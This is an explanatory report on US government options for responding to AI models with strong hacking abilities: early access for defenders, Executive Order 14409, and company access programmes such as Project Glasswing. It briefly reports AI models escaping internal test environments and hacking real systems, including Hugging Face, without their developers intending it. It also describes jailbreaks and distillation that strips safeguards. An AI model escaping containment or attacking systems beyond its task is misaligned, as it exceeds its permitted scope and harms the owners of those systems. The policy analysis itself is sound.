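# Government powers to respond to dangerous AI models: early access for cyber defenders and authority to halt deployment

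## Background on AI warnings, early access and halt orders

When an AI model proves good at breaking into computers, a government can give the people who defend software access to it before anyone else, halt its deployment, or do both. Governments now face this choice because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can find serious flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them with little human help. Officials who learn that a model can do this may have only days to decide who can use it, for how long and under what law.

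The US government faced that decision repeatedly in June 2026. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to such models. That month, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced them off the market, and the administration pushed OpenAI to limit the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

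### Where warnings come from

The developer is usually the first to learn what a model can do. Before OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it tested the model against the Chromium and Firefox browsers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its risk framework. Such tests are early and thorough, but the company selling the model chooses them and decides what counts as passing. OpenAI acknowledged that no benchmark threshold covers every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

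Government testers can supply a second opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and a version of the model solved it. Meserole (2026) described that result to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *The AI Security Landscape*. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI developers support. American government testing depends on the companies' consent. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

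Researchers outside the companies and government also find security flaws. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley used the leading models of the day to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, Meserole told the subcommittee. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

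Warnings also come from incidents. According to CyberScoop, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments over the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing their assigned tasks. Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, but they provide a warning only after harm has started.

Intelligence agencies can see what attackers are doing and what they may soon be able to do. In June 2026 an international alliance of such agencies warned that models capable of overwhelming government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Because this forecast is about the whole field, it might justify preparation but gives an official little ground for acting against one particular model.

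None of these warnings has to reach anyone with the power to respond. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, treats this as a separate gap because there are many tools for discovering dangerous capabilities and far fewer for making sure that somebody acts on the discovery. Mehta notes that neither of the two Commerce Department bodies best placed to collect incident reports has the legal mandate to demand them. The US government therefore learns about dangerous models mostly when companies choose to report them.

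If Meserole is right that the capabilities were predictable, a government could write its procedures before the next warning comes. Early in 2025, a group of researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%. The forecast was roughly right, which gives Meserole's claim some support. However, the test is only a proxy for hacking ability, and members of Meserole's organization have an interest in making their new models look unremarkable.

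### Why a flaw stays dangerous

A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both defenders, who can fix them, and attackers, who can exploit them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares the order's treatment of advanced models to the treatment of lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and have long been subject to export controls.

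Once a flaw is found, defenders have more work to do than attackers. An attacker needs only one vulnerable machine, while the defender has to write a patch, test it, distribute it and get every user to install it. Each machine remains vulnerable until it has the patch. Publishing the patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. CISA (2026), the federal cyber defence agency, warned in June that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on machines without it.

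Defenders were already slow to fix known flaws in 2025. Two CISA officials, in remarks reported by CyberScoop, cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. The number of flaws to fix is also growing. Microsoft released a record 600-plus fixes in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). In response, CISA requires federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days but lets them leave many others until the next upgrade. At one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait.

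Early access that gives a software company a head start of two or three weeks may be enough for it to find its worst bugs and write patches, but organisations typically take much longer to install them. Meserole expects the worst effects to fall on local governments and small water, energy and health operators, which skilled attackers used to ignore because they were not worth the effort.

ThreatCluster's *AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Show Low Exploitation Rates in 2026* (2026), a digest of findings by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-found flaws in the first half of 2026, about the same share as for flaws in general. But defenders found and reported many of those flaws, so the low rate could also result from their head start over attackers. The figure is a reason to doubt that every discovery is an emergency, but it is of little use in predicting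 what happens when attackers have the same model.

### The possible responses

The mildest response is staged access, in which the developer gives the model first to chosen users and to others later or with more restrictions. The chosen users are trusted partners, usually organisations that will look for flaws in important software and fix them. Companies started doing this without a government order, most visibly when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Staged access disadvantages everyone who isn't chosen. OpenAI complained in June that the arrangement for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

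A government can also ask a company to delay a release. The request has no legal force, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

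A release block goes further, because it is a binding decision that a model may not be released in the first place. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not provide one. Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic has asked for legislation that would let the government block or deter the deployment of models posing a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue and safeguards against misuse of the power.

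A halt order requires a company to suspend, restrict or shut down a model that already exists or is in use. By then customers have built the model into their work, and some may be using it to patch software, so halting it disrupts much more than a delay would. A bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security this power over systems the department deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face autonomously and without OpenAI intending it.

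The last possibility is to halt training or internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it. A block on public release covers neither, so it would not have contained the models that escaped from internal test environments in the summer of 2026. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for safeguards that cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Mehta counts internal systems among the least governed, because most product regulation applies only once a product leaves the company.

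Some AI companies already restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a new model and limits on its use by the company's own staff, CyberScoop reported. Amodei also discussed two ways to slow the whole industry: limiting the computing power available for AI research, and blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He preferred pauses in training, arguing that they reward companies for building safer technology, and suggested that Congress could empower a federal body to decide when a pause is needed.

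### What an order can reach

Whether any of these measures works depends on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

Most leading American models are available only through hosted access, which means people use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Every request goes through those servers, so the provider can refuse a customer, limit a feature or switch the model off. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 depend on this control. Automated classifiers check the model's output as it appears and can pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation, and suspicious activity can lead to a review of the whole account. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the provider can fix the safeguards for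 every user at once. A government that wants to restrict a hosted model can go to the provider, which is able to carry out the restriction.

After an order ends hosted access, the developer still has the model's weights. Its staff can keep running the model unless the order also covers internal deployment, and the order would not stop a thief who had copied the weights. Just Security explains that an adversary with the weights can run a model without restrictions and modify it for malicious purposes. The same article adds that a foreign adversary may not need the weights, because access to the public service may be enough to extract sensitive information.

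Halt orders are less effective against open-weight models than against hosted ones, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, and a US government team assessed it. The government could use the assessment to warn defenders about what the model can do, but no American order could retrieve the copies already downloaded around the world.

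Capabilities can also move from a hosted model to an open one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meserole warned that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that if its maker releases it openly, attackers can use those abilities with nothing to stop them. Once the student is public, an order that cuts off access to the teacher cannot keep those abilities from attackers.

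### The US agencies

Responsibility in the United States is spread over several bodies, with different powers and different masters.

- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. Its current name, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is longer, but its evaluations remain unclassified and focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
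- **NSA**, the National Security Agency, is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models are covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, as CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page sets out, and can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies.
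- **The Department of Homeland Security** is CISA's parent department and would hold the shutdown power under the bipartisan bill.
- **BIS**, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls for the Commerce Department and can require a company to obtain a licence before foreigners receive a controlled technology.

The bodies with the most technical knowledge of models have less power to compel companies than other bodies do. CAISI can test a model but cannot order it off the market. BIS's legal tools cover exports, so it can restrict foreign access to a model, but the model can be just as dangerous when used domestically.

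### From warning to restoration

Each case is easier to follow as six steps: warning, assessment, decision, execution, review and restoration. A warning brings a danger to officials' attention. Assessment establishes how serious the danger is, which for a model depends on what it can do, who can access it and whether its safeguards work. Someone with authority then decides how to respond. If the response relies on a legal power, the decision needs a trigger, which is the finding or event that allows officials to use that power. The company normally executes the decision by restricting the model. A court or another independent body then reviews whether the decision was justified. Restoration means lifting the restriction, possibly with conditions.

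Mehta's proposal covers roughly the first four steps, using a model of "finders", "coordinators" and "defenders" borrowed from earlier work. Finders report a danger, a government coordinator ranks it by its possible reach and by whether other laboratories share the problem, and a group of specialists acts on a plan agreed in advance. Review and restoration need separate attention because a restriction can remain in place after the danger that justified it has passed.

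GPT-5.6 went through most of the sequence in about two weeks. OpenAI provided the warning by showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. According to Stan, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then held the conversations that led to the request. OpenAI carried it out on 26 June by opening the preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). During the preview, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

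The process had no review step, because a request creates no order to appeal against. OpenAI could do little except say publicly that it did not want the process to become the norm. On 7 July the company announced that general release would follow two days later. Axios's source described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." By that account, the government had no restriction to lift and no obligation to explain which test results had settled the matter.

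## How AI companies choose which cyber defenders get access first

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was already admitting security specialists to its more permissive models under its own rules. In June, the US government approved the first users of GPT-5.6. The two company-run programmes provide most of the evidence on whether early access helps defenders and what can go wrong when companies decide who gets it.

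### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance.

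Anthropic held the model back because it lacked safeguards strong enough to stop customers from using the same skills for attacks. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first and to release Mythos-class models widely once the safeguards worked. In the meantime, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

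AI companies have a good reason to start with large software makers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen well-placed partners can protect billions of people. But by choosing partners this way, AI companies left out the hospitals and water companies that have to install the updates.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity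 program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later Anthropic offered members an upgrade to Mythos 5, which a US government order suspended later that month.

### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the programme's early weeks, according to the company's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 using Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6.

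*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's gain both to much more capable models and to engineers who became much better at steering them and filtering out noise. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that other early users also found that results depended on skilled people directing the models and checking their work.

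Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' results, because publishing a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

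By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of the software, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It says that most reports were recent and that it probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. It also concedes that the programme was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

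Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that is publicly available. Anthropic did not say how severe those flaws were, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Still, it gives a plausible explanation for the gap, which is that a business can fix its own software directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

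### How large the jump was

If older models could have found the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders less time than Anthropic suggested. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached one conclusion about finding flaws and another about exploiting them.

Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because several tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because some benchmarks were too easy to separate them.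 In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Mythos Preview's biggest improvement was in simulated attacks with many steps.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of those flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better.

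Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but thought the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. Epoch AI's results partly support Evans, but they also suggest that the case for restriction is stronger than the sceptics allow. Attackers need working exploits, and Mythos Preview's lead over other models was largest in writing them, while defenders excluded from Glasswing could already find many flaws with public models.

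### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to admit many more people and verify who they are. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

At the lowest tier, users prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2026)). They then get OpenAI's ordinary models, which refuse fewer of their requests for security work. Users who can show that they are professional defenders may apply for higher tiers. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted users in the highest tier. It trained this version to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs, so that defenders can look for flaws without the source code.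 OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it cannot see what customers are doing, for example when a customer's contract stops it from keeping any data.

OpenAI's argument was partly a criticism of Anthropic's approach, though it did not name Anthropic. It said that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that access should depend on objective, increasingly automated checks. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company's action plan, adds that criminals will use whatever models they can get, so restricting access to a very small group of approved partners leaves most defenders without the tools they need. Under the plan, stronger capabilities require stricter vetting and monitoring. OpenAI can also cut a user's quota, demand new proof of identity, move the user to a lower tier or remove access.

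Under the action plan, OpenAI intends to reach small hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities, many of which could not operate such a model themselves, through other organisations. These include industry bodies, large security vendors, programmes that CISA supports and firms that run security for others.

In practice the two companies were closer than OpenAI's language suggested. Willison observed that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application, which did not seem very different from Anthropic's system. Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's design. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

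| Tier | Intended users | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose core work is authorised attack testing | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

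Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier, where Anthropic and the US government review every application together. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for this tier, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only the first tier.

### The theory of differential access

Both programmes apply what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes three approaches. Under "Promote Access", a developer spreads low-risk capabilities as widely as it can. Under "Manage Access", it controls who receives medium-risk capabilities and directs them to priority defenders. Under "Deny by Default", it reserves the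 most dangerous capabilities, comparable to those of a nation state, for a few selected defenders. Glasswing began close to "Deny by Default", and the upper tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber are an example of "Manage Access".

A developer following the IAPS method first assesses what the model can do, including what others might get it to do with further training or better tools. It then sets a goal, such as giving vulnerability researchers a head start, and judges candidates on whether they can use the model securely and how much other people depend on them. A large cloud company scores well on both criteria, but the two often conflict. A rural hospital, for example, may be vital to its patients but unable to secure the model or act on its results.

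IAPS wants government to fill such gaps by helping to evaluate cyber capabilities, funding defensive research and testing, providing technical guidance on access controls, giving developers incentives to favour strategically important defenders, and offering grants, training and technical help to organisations that are slow to adopt AI.

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a later IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, turns this into a programme for the US administration. The White House would lead a task force to decide which federal systems and infrastructure operators need access most, then negotiate agreements with developers covering current and future models. Agencies would use AI to repair software the government wrote for itself, which Glasswing does not cover and nobody else can fix. Federal bodies would also test automated attack simulations on their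 own networks and write standards for defensive AI. The memo's main argument for involving the government is that officials have classified intelligence about attackers and know which systems federal missions depend on, information that the companies lack.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Access to these models has commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access may be able to build products that its excluded rivals cannot match. The AI companies that grant access also sell it, which lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

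The rules can also change quickly. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June it began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model. These safeguards may have justified the release, but Anthropic made that judgement about its own product.

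Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, told a panel in June that private companies should not settle such questions alone. He called for a public, transparent and coordinated process, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar suggestion in April, writing that an independent body might be best suited to such work in the medium term. Under its October rules, however, Anthropic still decides. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and rejected applicants can reapply to the company after seven days.

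R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes tiered access because it says the practice favours some firms, usually large ones. It argues that government selection would be no better because companies would spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of research. It would rather AI companies sold their best models to everyone. R Street argues that a bank with the same model as its attackers has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds.

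That works for a bank with a large security team, but not for a water utility that runs a supplier's software and cannot see the code. R Street also relies on tests by Aisle, a security start-up, in which all eight models, some of them small, cheap and open, detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which is much easier than having them search a whole operating system for it. If cheap open models do find the same flaws, excluded defenders can use them too, which makes the exclusion less harmful than R Street says.

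### Staff, money and stolen access

The objection about small operators is harder to answer. According to Garg, an organisation with a frontier model has to run it, confirm the findings, decide which matter most and install the fixes at scale. Many organisations cannot. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that poorer sectors often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". Hospitals and utilities also run their systems day and night, so each patch may cause an interruption they can't tolerate.

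Intermediaries are the most practical response so far. Besides OpenAI's plan, Anthropic's October rules let a security firm use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firm's staff review the results and the customer never operates the model. Public money could pay for more of this. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes a one-time $500 million federal programme of matching credits, and CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs at local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest AI systems that recommend other protections where patching is impractical. All of these measures still require someone on site who can make the changes.

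Running costs add to the problem. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and compare relying on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they put into Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Defenders could cut costs by using cheaper models for routine scanning and saving the expensive ones for difficult systems, but attackers can save money with cheaper models too. When AISI ran simulated network attacks, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which did not get as far.

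Each partner also gives attackers another way to reach the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview in April, in part because one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks. The provider can shut out intruders it discovers and demand better security from its partners. Anthropic's two higher tiers now require background checks and phishing-resistant logins. These conditions are sensible, but small organisations will find them the hardest to meet, so fewer of them will get access.

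### How much time a head start buys

All these difficulties make it harder to repair software in time. Shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, three security organisations warned in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that in the near term defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them. At the June panel, Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, said the 30 days in the government's new voluntary scheme might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to build a response.

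An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose the number of unpatched systems halves every 60 days. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is then 2 to the power of −*t*/60. The third column of the table is for a patch that exists on the first day, and the last column is for one that arrives on day 90, the software industry's usual deadline for disclosing a flaw after finding it.

| Length of head start | Roughly equal to | Still unpatched if the patch exists on day 1 | Still unpatched if the patch arrives on day 90 |
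|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | One month | 71% | 100% |
| 90 days | Three months | 35% | 100% |
| 120 days | Four months | 25% | 71% |
| 200 days | Six and a half months | 10% | 28% |

The 60-day figure is an assumption, and real patching is less regular. Cloud services can update everything in hours, while some old industrial equipment never gets a patch, so the true curve probably falls faster at first and then flattens. The last column matters more than the exact rate, because a month of early access protects almost nobody whose supplier needs the full 90 days to produce a patch.

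How long the head start lasts depends largely on how quickly other developers catch up. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Under the illustrative assumptions, a lag of that length leaves about a tenth of systems exposed if patches are immediate and more than a quarter if they take 90 days. In June, Anthropic similarly forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

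*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure came from longer simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

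Some headline scores understate the gap between Chinese and American models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI had already described CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. On ExploitBench, which tests the harder job of building exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models.

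Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that such progress makes restrictions on closed models pointless. That would follow if the restrictions were meant to keep the capability from attackers permanently. AISI instead sees the lag as time to prepare, so on its view a delay of four to seven months is worthwhile if defenders use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also staged access to GLM-5.3, but released the weights after only two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners. In the example, 85% of systems would still be vulnerable after two weeks, even if patches were ready on the first day.

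Defenders may also lose the last part of their early-access window once patches are published. Anthropic's tests support CISA's warning about published patches, since its models could turn some of them into working attacks. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3, an open model, could do the same with fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers with an open model can therefore start work on flaws like these the day the fix becomes public. From then on, users' protection depends on how quickly they get the update, no matter how long the software maker had the better model to itself.

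## The voluntary system under Executive Order 14409

Anthropic and OpenAI built their access programmes without waiting for the US government to design one. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily show officials a powerful model early and work with them to choose its first users. The order also requires agencies to help repair the software that such a model can break into.

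### Earlier testing agreements and an abandoned draft

The government was already testing some models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that CAISI leads the evaluations of these companies' models and sees early versions of them.

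That same day, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that voluntary testing was about as far as the president could go, because no existing statute clearly allowed the government to require it. They proposed that CAISI test each major model two or three weeks before release. They thought companies would agree because none would want to explain, after a wave of attacks, why it had skipped the test. If CAISI found a serious danger, CISA could draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help local governments, businesses and others protect their networks.

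Under this plan, a worrying test result would trigger help for defenders but no restrictions on the model. The plan fits the law only loosely, though. Before spending the money, CISA's director must find that a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently, and a new model makes many attacks more likely without providing evidence of any particular one.

A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model, which the final version cut to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony for the draft on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but Semafor calls it voluntary, so it is unclear how much AI companies gained from the final version. They had argued that mandatory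 tests would handicap them against Chinese rivals and set a precedent for government gatekeeping.

The shorter, 30-day window often leaves officials too little time to report a flaw and see it patched before any outside partner has the model. They could have done so with 90 days of access, which matches the usual deadline for disclosing a flaw, if they reported the flaw early on.

### How a model moves through the scheme

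Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. They first had to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

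Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to stay just under the threshold. It also means that developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model qualifies, so they have to ask. A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If the answer is yes, it gives the government access for up to 30 days.
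3. It works with the government to select trusted partners, who get the model next.
4. It releases the model more widely, on a date that the order does not set.

Under section 3(b)(ii), the 30 days are for the government's access to models before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The defenders' head start begins only after that. Many news reports wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release. The Next Web wrote that companies would submit models 30 days before release, and Newsday wrote that officials would vet them for up to a month before their public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the defenders' head start, so its text would allow a company to release a model to the public the day after its partners receive it, or officials to press the company to wait for months.

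Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but it gives companies limited protection. It applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models later in June. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials began to treat the scheme as compulsory, a company could not sue under section 3(c) and would have to rely on another law.

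### The clearinghouse and help for small operators

Section 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws to keep teams from interfering with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

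A central body might ease the kind of overload that maintainers suffered during Project Glasswing. As more companies scan the same open-source code, that body could weed out duplicate reports and send maintainers the worst flaws first.

The clearinghouse would hold a list of unpatched flaws that attackers would want, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such information in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order also does not require the clearinghouse to report every flaw to the software's maker. The Treasury must consult the NSA when forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA uses unpatched flaws to break into foreign networks.

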